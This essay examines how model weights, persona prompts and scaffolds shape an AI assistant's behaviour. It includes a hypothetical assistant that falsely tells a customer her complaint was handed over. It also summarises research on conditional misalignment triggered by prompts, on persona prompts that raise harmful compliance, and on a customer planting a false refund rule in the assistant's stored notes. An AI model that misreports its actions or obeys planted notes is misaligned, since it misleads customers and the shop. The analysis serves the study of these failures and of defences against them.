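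In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example of insecure code, then removed the line after training. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but it showed far less hostility elsewhere than a model trained on the same examples without the line. A more specific prompt, describing a model whose code often has a subtle error, also worked. A closely matched control prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the prompt's meaning matters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that most strongly elicit a bad behaviour before training are best at preventing the model from learning it.

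Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. But a character doesn't seem necessary to explain Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

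Tan and colleagues suggest that the line makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model generally. If a prompt raises the probability of a training answer from 1% to 90%, the training loss, $-\log p$, falls from 4.6 to 0.1, leaving little to correct. This explanation applies equally well to malice and Spanish. Inoculation is therefore consistent with the persona selection model, but it doesn't show that the language model represents a persona.

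Another of their experiments shows how much a short prompt's effect can depend on the weights. They first trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after this training, once the model had learned which behaviour went with each name.

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that restoring the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. An instruction against hostility that produces hostility comes close to a trigger in Fodor's narrow sense, because its meaning doesn't make the response appropriate. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*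 (2026) reports that prompts restore more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the original inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern without inoculation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user said it was a fishing trip. The researchers suggest that such models learn "conditional personas", which would mean that a system prompt can evoke a character its writer doesn't know about.

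### Characters inside the network

Kauvar (2025) published a short study in *Circuits Updates* of how a persona instruction changes the answer to a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was told "You are a preschool student" and asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{3}$, when it had no system prompt or was told it was a graduate student.

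Kauvar traced which features contributed to the reply. The words "preschool student" activated features for children of preschool age, although the prompt never mentions an age. These led to features for speaking as a child, which strengthened the features behind "I don't know". A feature for difficult problems also contributed, and the same preschooler did answer when asked for the square root of 25. When Kauvar strengthened one of the preschool features threefold without the persona prompt, the model gave its age as five. Anthropic's team presents this result as preliminary. If it holds up, the weights supplied the child's age, manner and ignorance from a two-word description in the prompt.

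In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had three open models answer 240 questions under each prompt. For every role, they averaged the activations over replies that were sufficiently in character. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the models' default behaviour. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another. The default Assistant is at one end, near consultants and reviewers, and bards, ghosts and hermits are at the other.

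To test whether this direction exists before post-training, the researchers ran the same replies through the pretrained version of one model and found nearly identical patterns. Some of that similarity might come from the identical text, whatever the weights. Their steering experiment is better evidence. Pushing pretrained models towards the Assistant end of the direction made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often in religious terms. So the Assistant seems to draw a good deal on helpful human characters that models learn in pretraining.

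Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Harmful requests succeeded 65 to 89% of the time when the prompt assigned a persona likely to cooperate, and at most 4.5% of the time without a persona. They measured distance from the Assistant along a direction in the models' activations. Limiting how far the activations could move from the Assistant along this direction cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. This distance does not measure harmfulness, since prompts for an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far, but the model was more harmful as the demon.

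Models also drifted away from the Assistant without any persona prompt, mainly when simulated users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but it predicted the change since the previous reply poorly. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on its previous position. This is some evidence against the idea that a persona is an attractor that a conversation settles into, though earlier replies also influence what the user writes.

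### Expert personas

Prompting guides often recommend assigning a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested this on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the system prompt didn't improve performance. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that expert personas didn't reliably raise newer models' accuracy on difficult academic questions either. Personas of experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did.

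Personas do change the manner of a model's responses. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories of a benchmark of open-ended requests, including gains of 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering. With a writing persona, the score for an email asking a supervisor for feedback rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. The new version had a subject line and listed what the supervisor should comment on. But the personas lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and longer descriptions lowered it more than short ones.

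The selection account explains why a persona can lower accuracy more easily than raise it. A model can play somebody who knows less than it does, as Kauvar's preschooler shows, but telling it to be a physicist doesn't give it new knowledge of physics. The default Assistant may also already be too close to an expert for an expert persona to change much. This would fit Lennart Meincke's remark in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. Meincke is one of Basil's co-authors.

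These studies don't rule out that system prompts can improve accuracy. A prompt that includes the shop's returns policy gives the model the answers, whereas a job title only refers to knowledge.

### A character nobody has met

All these studies used familiar types, and a prompt can only select a physicist or a ghost because people have written about so many of them. Suppose the shop instead makes up a character by drawing three rules at random, one from each of three lists of a thousand:

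> You are Osk. End every refusal with the name of a river. Become more formal each time a customer is kind. Never use the word "sorry".

The lists allow a billion different characters, so drawing one at random supplies about 30 bits of information. Those bits can't have come from the weights, just as the random cipher table couldn't have. If the assistant refuses a late return and signs off with "the Danube", the rule came from the prompt, though the model already knew the names of rivers.

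The rules don't cover whether Osk is honest or patient, or what he tells a customer when nobody knows whether her parcel will arrive in time. Training has to fill these gaps. The model may keep the Assistant's habits or take on those of characters Osk resembles, perhaps a stiff clerk in an old novel. *Story Imprinting* makes the second possibility more credible, because the effect it reports also appeared when a system prompt gave the model a persona other than the Assistant.

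The shop could separate the two sources by giving Osk's prompt to several models. If all of them name rivers but only some admit that they don't know about the parcel, the first trait comes from the prompt and the second from the weights. The shop could also change one rule at a time. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a prompt gives a simulated person a high or low appetite for risk. The person then chooses between two sales regions, where risk matters, and between two colours of phone case, where it doesn't. A selective prompt would change only the first choice. Both choices are needed because a model that ignored the prompt wouldn't change the colour either. For Osk, the shop could replace "more formal" with "less formal" and check whether his honesty changes too. If it does, the rule has brought in character traits that the shop didn't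 write.

A defender of the selection account might reply that Osk was already in the model, since pretraining teaches a model to combine traits in new ways. In the formula from *R²A*, the persona $z$ would then have to include the rule about rivers, and selecting Osk would take the same 30 bits as describing him. The reply has the same weakness as saying that a new laptop already contains every program it could run.

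Marks and colleagues don't need to claim that a model can already play every possible character equally well, and some of their advice counts against that claim. They want developers to add new kinds of AI character to the training data when a desired trait, such as being comfortable with being switched off, is rare in fiction. Developers would have less reason to do this if the claim were true.

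### Whose traits they are

Henry Shevlin notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that people have become strikingly more willing to attribute minds to AI systems. But someone who describes "the AI" as formal might mean the model, the character or the particular conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act, and that instability may be the most serious objection to saying language models have them. Osk is clearly unstable, since his formality disappears if the shop deletes three sentences from the system prompt. The model keeps only the general disposition to play whatever character a prompt describes.

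One of their replies is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the changing behaviour. Osk makes the simple version of this hard to believe. If a customer finds the rivers irritating and the assistant keeps naming them, it isn't trying to please her. A defender could say it is trying to please the shop, but a goal of pleasing whoever wrote the highest-ranking instructions is hard to distinguish from a disposition to follow instructions.

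Experiments give some evidence both for and against traits that belong to the model rather than to a persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in the activations that predicts which task the default Assistant prefers. The same direction helped predict the choices of a prompted evil persona, whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. In one model, shifting the activations along this direction changed the choices of all six personas tested. The personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms for having preferences, but the preferences themselves vary with the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences behind them.

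Marks and colleagues, however, describe a case in which the Assistant's preferences appeared outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained network showed no such preference. Post-training seems to have changed more than how the model plays one character, although the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the words the model wrote for the user.

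Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that every session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers defends a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this view concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the more interesting problem of what we are interacting with. On Chalmers's view, it makes no difference that Osk has no precedent, because a conversation with Osk has a memory, and its quasi-agent can be formal even though the shop invented the habit that morning.

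*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead argues that characters themselves may really exist and have beliefs and desires, since attributing these states to them predicts a conversation better than lower-level descriptions do. A character need not belong to any one model, so Osk could survive if the shop changed models mid-conversation.

That account also requires earlier mental states to cause later ones, as an experience causes a memory. Two customers who write to Osk at the same moment start two conversations with no memories in common. Both will hear about rivers, but the late parcel comes up in only one conversation. If continuity depends on such causes, the customers are talking to two characters who share a name and three rules, so the character here is very close to Chalmers's conversation.

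## What scaffolds add to a model

Osk can recognise a customer who wrote last week only if the scaffold stores a note about her and puts it in the context when she returns. The weights stay the same between conversations, and the shop wrote Osk's prompt before she got in touch. A scaffold can therefore give an assistant information that neither the weights nor a fixed system prompt contains.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a scaffold as three procedures. The first, $C$, builds the context $c_t$ from the current state $S_t$, which includes the conversation so far, any files and the remaining budget. The model then produces an output $a_t$. The second procedure, $U$, carries out any action in that output, which gives an observation $o_t$ and a new state:

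$$c_t = C(S_t), \qquad a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid c_t; \theta), \qquad (o_t, S_{t+1}) \sim U(S_t, a_t)$$

These steps repeat until the third procedure, $T$, ends the run. Only the middle step uses the weights $\theta$. $C$ can influence the model only by changing its input. $U$ runs after the model has produced its output and can carry out, change or block a request in that output.

### Eliciting, supplying and constraining

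Part of a scaffold elicits if it gets the model to use an ability it already has. It supplies if it adds information or effects that the weights can't produce, and it constrains if code limits what happens whatever the model writes. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide scaffolds into six parts, and most of them do more than one of these things in the shop's assistant:

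| Part | Example from the shop | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns a web form into text and adds the customer's order record | Supplies facts |
| Context manager | Adds the returns policy when a message mentions a return, and shortens old messages | Supplies facts and makes them easier to use |
| Control loop | Calls the model again after each tool result, up to ten times | Elicits further steps and constrains their number |
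| Action interface | Describes the hand-over tool and runs it | Elicits a request and supplies a ticket |
| Store of state and files | Keeps notes on customers and open tickets | Supplies memory |
| Verification and governance | Blocks refunds above 100 and returns an error message | Constrains refunds and elicits another attempt |

The hand-over tool does all three. Its description is text in the context that elicits a request from the model, which uses its trained ability to recognise a dispute. The function then opens a ticket, which text alone can't do, and returns a number that the shop's database has just assigned. The model couldn't have known that number, just as it couldn't have known a cipher table drawn at random after training. If the request lacks an order number, the function can reject it, even if the model has already told the customer that a colleague will be in touch.

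Some scaffold parts only make better use of ability the model already has, though they seem to add more. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists majority voting as a scaffold part. The scaffold asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer, which strengthens whichever tendency the weights already have. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, a vote among five answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 32%.

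A scaffold can add something new by testing the model's answers. A model that solves a programming task in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A good set of tests can pick out the attempt that works, even if the model couldn't have identified it.

A scaffold can also prevent a model from giving answers it could otherwise have given. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient records, the scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good the answers were. For questions answered in all five scaffolds, average scores mostly differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answer rates differed by up to 0.54. These questions may have been the easier ones, so some of the missing answers would probably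 have been wrong.

The researchers also built a scaffold and switched off one part at a time. When they turned off the summaries of older history, the history exceeded its space limit in 67 of 72 browser runs with the model Qwen3.6-35B. The model's average score on those tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. The same model had written the summaries, so the scaffold hadn't added any medical knowledge. It had controlled when the model wrote summaries, stored them and put them back in the context.

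### When code does the model's work

Sometimes the scaffold's code does so much of a task that the model hardly matters. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent downloads pages of trade records from an unreliable source and removes duplicates. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

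The researchers then left those steps to the model and compared its records with the correct ones. Eight models' scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Both changes were necessary. The original scoring program mainly checked the submission's form and gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

In the original set-up, the code determined most of the result, so neither the specification view nor the trigger view describes it well. The shop's scaffold does something similar on a small scale if it adds up an invoice itself and gives the model the total. If the model instead writes a short program for the sum and the scaffold runs it, the model chooses the right calculation and the computer guarantees that the arithmetic is correct.

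### External memory and universal computation

A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens that reads at most $N$ of them has no more than about $V^N$ possible contexts. This number is enormous but finite, which limits what the model can do by itself. For example, it can't check whether an arbitrarily long row of brackets balances, because a long enough row could open more brackets than the model has contexts to count them with. A scaffold can remove this limit by storing the row in a file and showing the model one piece at a time.

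In "Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" (2023), Dale Schuurmans proved that external memory can turn an existing language model into a universal computer, which can run any program if it has enough memory and time. He used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B and left its weights unchanged. His scaffold stores text under labels. At each step it fetches a prompt, fills in stored values and calls the model, then uses simple pattern matching to turn the output into new entries.

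The prompts describe a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to handle at most 30 combinations of state and symbol. Schuurmans checked that it handled them correctly. The model always chose its most probable token, so it would give the same output whenever a combination came up again, and this finite check was enough to cover computations of any length. The scaffold had to be simple, because if it could already run any program without the model, the proof wouldn't show anything about the model.

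The Turing-complete transformer of Qiu and his co-authors had weights designed by mathematicians and used its own output as memory. Schuurmans instead used a trained model with external memory. We still learn little from his result about what training put in the weights, because the prompts contain the machine's rules and a 30-row table could replace the model. But the result does show that a scaffold can extend what the whole system can compute without changing the weights. This is hard to describe as triggering, since the weights didn't contain the extra memory.

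Ordinary agents are also much less reliable than this construction, because they keep encountering contexts nobody has checked, and small error rates add up over long tasks.

### Measuring models against scaffolds

Several groups have run the same models in different scaffolds to find out whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of agents on tasks such as coding and web browsing. The data covered 18 models, usually with one general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. The benchmark and the cost of a run together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold as a factor explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the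 cost.

Gundlach and colleagues call this a first pass and note that the results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. Controlling for cost may also understate the models' contribution, since better models often cost more to run.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from the same leaderboard with a different statistical method. Across nine benchmarks, they found about even odds that models varied more than scaffolds. They also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so any estimate of how much scaffolds vary is very uncertain.

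Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found a much larger effect. They built three scaffolds and ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each on 100 coding tasks. The simplest scaffold didn't retry failed tool calls or shorten the context, while the most elaborate did both, checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

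Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found almost the opposite on 642 coding tasks. They ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three publicly available scaffolds. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the particular combination of model and scaffold 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained variation between runs.

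Those percentages look small partly because they describe variation in single successes and failures. If we leave out the task and the unexplained variation, the model accounts for about 80% of the rest, the scaffold for 9% and the combination of the two for 11%. The scaffold made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

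Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), found an even larger difference in token use. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also produced the same typical failures with both models, such as idle loops in one scaffold, which suggests those failures came from the scaffold.

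In the medical study, the model explained 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold 12% and their combination another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. No scaffold was best for every model and every kind of task.

A scaffold can greatly affect a single model's performance. Zhang and Xu's group cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of coding tasks in the SWE-Agent scaffold, but only 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. This comparison covers one model, so it doesn't show whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

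### Why the results disagree

The studies sampled very different models, scaffolds and tasks:

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18, from several companies and release dates | Usually one general and one specialised | Eight or so agent benchmarks | Scaffolds explained more at a given cost |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54, counting reasoning settings separately | 13, usually two or three per benchmark | Nine agent benchmarks | No clear winner |
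| Zhang and Xu's group | Three with similar scores | Three designed to differ | 100 coding tasks | Scaffolds mattered more |
| Dan and colleagues | Three open-weight models, one clearly weaker | Three publicly available | 642 coding tasks | Models mattered more |
| Vats and Golev | Two | Three publicly available | 50 terminal tasks | Small differences in success, large ones in cost |
| Wang, Zhao and Ding | Five open-weight models | Five publicly available | 107 medical tasks | Models mattered more |

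Zhang and Xu's group chose their models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the models had little room to differ. Their scaffolds varied more, from a bare loop to one with many checks. Dan's group used one model that was well behind the other two, but their three scaffolds were more alike because all of them could run shell commands. Scaffolds would have explained far more of the variance if the group had included one that couldn't edit files.

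In the medical study, whether scaffolds seemed to matter more than models depended on which models the researchers counted. On questions about long patient records, variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models when they counted all five models. When they counted only their three main models, the ratio rose to 1.45 in the same data.

How much a scaffold improves success also depends on the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of Dan's tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could raise their scores by at most five percentage points. A scaffold's effect is easier to see on tasks where the model often fails for reasons the scaffold can fix.

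The choice of models to compare also affects how well rankings hold across scaffolds. On the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58% chance that two models would keep the same order after a change of scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the ranking partly reversed when models moved from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code. Yet Hardy and colleagues estimated that CORE-Bench Hard preserves rankings across scaffolds better than the other benchmarks they compared. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the Claude Code comparison covered only Claude models, whose order is easier to change than that of a wider range of models.

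Hardy and colleagues also showed that running more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers have to test more scaffolds to learn how a ranking depends on them.

### Shares of variance and shares of responsibility

The geneticist Richard Lewontin described a deeper problem with such figures in "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" (1974), which criticised attempts to divide the causes of human traits between genes and environment. When causes interact, the share of the variance attributed to each doesn't measure how much of the result it is responsible for. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, he argued, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide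 the credit by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

Take three invented models and three invented scaffolds, with each score showing the percentage of tasks solved:

| | Plain loop | Loop with checks | Loop with checks and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 | 85 |
| Model B | 40 | 76 | 77 |
| Model C | 78 | 86 | 86 |

Suppose a researcher tests only models A and B in the first two scaffolds. The overall average is 70. Model A averages 82 and model B averages 58, so each is 12 points from the overall average, and the model's part of the variance is $12^2 = 144$. The scaffolds average 60 and 80, so each is 10 points from the overall average, and the scaffold's part is $10^2 = 100$.

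Model A scores 80 in the plain loop, eight points above the 70 + 12 − 10 = 72 it would score if the two effects added up. The other three scores also differ from their additive predictions by eight points, so the interaction contributes $8^2 = 64$ to the variance. The total variance is 308, and the model's share is $144/308$, or 47%.

Other researchers could choose a different two-by-two part of the same table:

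| Models tested | Scaffolds tested | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Plain loop, loop with checks | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| A and C | Plain loop, loop with checks | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| A and B | Loop with checks, loop with checks and search | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Model A in the loop with checks solves 84% of the tasks in all three samples, so it makes no sense to credit the model with none of that score in one study and 98% of it in another. The 0% means only that models A and C have the same average.

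The same thing happens with real scores. If we leave Inkling out of Dan's results and recalculate from the published averages, the model's share drops from about 80% to a third, and the interaction's share becomes the largest. The remaining differences are small enough to be mostly chance, so the new shares mean very little.

A comparison between two particular set-ups doesn't depend on what else is tested. In the invented table, adding checks to the plain loop raises model B's score by 36 points and model A's by 4. A company that uses model B needs to know the first figure, not how much scaffolds matter in general. Variance shares are still useful for deciding what a benchmark should vary, as long as people remember that, like causal specificity, they are relative to a chosen range of options.

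### Training a model inside its scaffold

Developers can train a model in the scaffold that customers will use. They run it on many tasks with the scaffold's tools and error messages, and use reinforcement learning to reward successful runs. A behaviour that the scaffold once had to elicit can then become the model's default. Guo's survey calls this "internalisation" and lists planning, tool use, verification and recovery from errors among the behaviours that developers increasingly train into models.

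A scaffold can prompt habits that a model could also learn in training, such as running tests after editing code. In Dan's data, agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, even after controlling for scaffold and run length. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to reach a final test when a task is going well. If testing does help, a developer could add a reminder to the scaffold or train the model until it tests without one. After such training, the reminder would make little difference.

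Training can't move everything into the weights. The shop could train its model on simulated complaints until it requests a hand-over for every billing dispute, even without the line in the prompt. But the model would still need the scaffold to open the ticket, and would still have to read this morning's orders from the database.

Habits from training can also conflict with a new scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding hid the tools behind a search function, so a model had to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. The models found the tools but called them directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the calls. Qwen3.6-35B did this in 95 of 96 clinical-calculation runs and used three times as many tokens for the same average score. The models probably learned to call tools by name in training, although the study didn't test this.

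In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the parts of a scaffold work together in simulated homes, mazes and cities. In a game about running a delivery business, one scaffold had GPT-5 mini alternate between reasoning and acting. Replacing that scaffold's simple memory with a more structured one raised the average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67. The structured memory helped less consistently when the model only reasoned step by step. They also report that models trained with reinforcement learning work best when that training includes the scaffold they will later use.

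Companies that make both models and scaffolds may have an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. They suggest that Anthropic could train the model in the scaffold and adapt the scaffold to the model, but say they can't tell from their data whether this explains the result.

Such training also makes variance shares harder to interpret. If every developer trained its models to check their work, a scaffold that required checks would add little, and its share of the variance would fall. The checks could matter as much as before, but the models would now do them without the scaffold.

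### Questionnaires and agents

Researchers often study a model's values by asking it what it would do. Such a questionnaire is a very simple scaffold. It gives the model a short description of a situation and a few options, records one answer and stops. The model's output probabilities depend on its context, so these answers aren't direct evidence of what it will do after fifty tool calls, when its context includes a long history and an error message.

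Suppose a questionnaire asks the shop's model whether an assistant should ever tell a customer that it has passed on a complaint when it hasn't, and the model always answers "no". Later, the hand-over tool returns an unclear error, and the assistant tells a customer that a colleague has her case. The question stated that the complaint hadn't been passed on, but during the hand-over the assistant had to notice that no ticket existed. The model's answer may still be good evidence that it can recognise the lie when somebody describes it.

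Agents also have more opportunities to go wrong. If a model breaks a rule in one call in a thousand, a 50-item questionnaire will probably miss it. An agent that makes 200 calls would break the rule at least once in 18% of runs, if the calls are independent.

In "The Personality Illusion" (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires poorly predicted their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, such as tests of risk-taking. Persona prompts changed the answers more reliably than the behaviour. The tasks didn't put the models in a scaffold with tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

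Questionnaires may still predict some of what agents do. If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant's traits should carry over to some extent from answering questions to using tools. Researchers could test this by giving many models the same questionnaire, running each model in several scaffolds, and checking whether the answers predict which agents break the rules. Using several scaffolds would show whether a prediction holds across scaffolds or only in one.

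### Are tools part of the mind?

Philosophers have argued about similar cases in people. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. They stress that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

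Osk's file of customer notes could meet similar conditions if the scaffold put the relevant note in every context. On this view, the assistant as a whole would remember that a customer prefers email, although nothing in the weights records it.

Kim Sterelny, in "Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?" (2010), prefers to treat such tools as supports for the mind. He compares them to cooking, which softens food before we eat it. Human digestion has come to depend on cooking, but that doesn't make a saucepan part of the digestive system. Supports differ in how much people trust them, how closely they fit one person, and how many people share them. Otto's notebook is an extreme case because it belongs to him alone and he relies on it completely. The shop's order database is more like a public library because staff and other software also use it.

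Trust is a particular problem for Osk. A customer could write "I am entitled to a full refund on any order" in a message, and the scaffold might save that sentence as a note. If the model trusted its notes as Otto trusts his, the customer could use the file to change the shop's policy. The shop would want the model to check some notes before relying on them, which makes those notes less like Otto's memory.

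Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the extended mind more directly in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001). They argue that something can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. They also think that mental states have meaning by themselves, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people agree on how to read it. This second argument would exclude Osk's notes from the mind too. It might also exclude the model, if the meaning of its words comes only from the people who wrote its training text. Someone who accepts that conclusion would deny that Osk has a mind for the notes to extend.

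This dispute doesn't settle how much the weights contribute. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the file is part of the assistant's mind, and the assistant remembered the customer's preference before the model read the note. The preference was still stored in the file, not in the weights.
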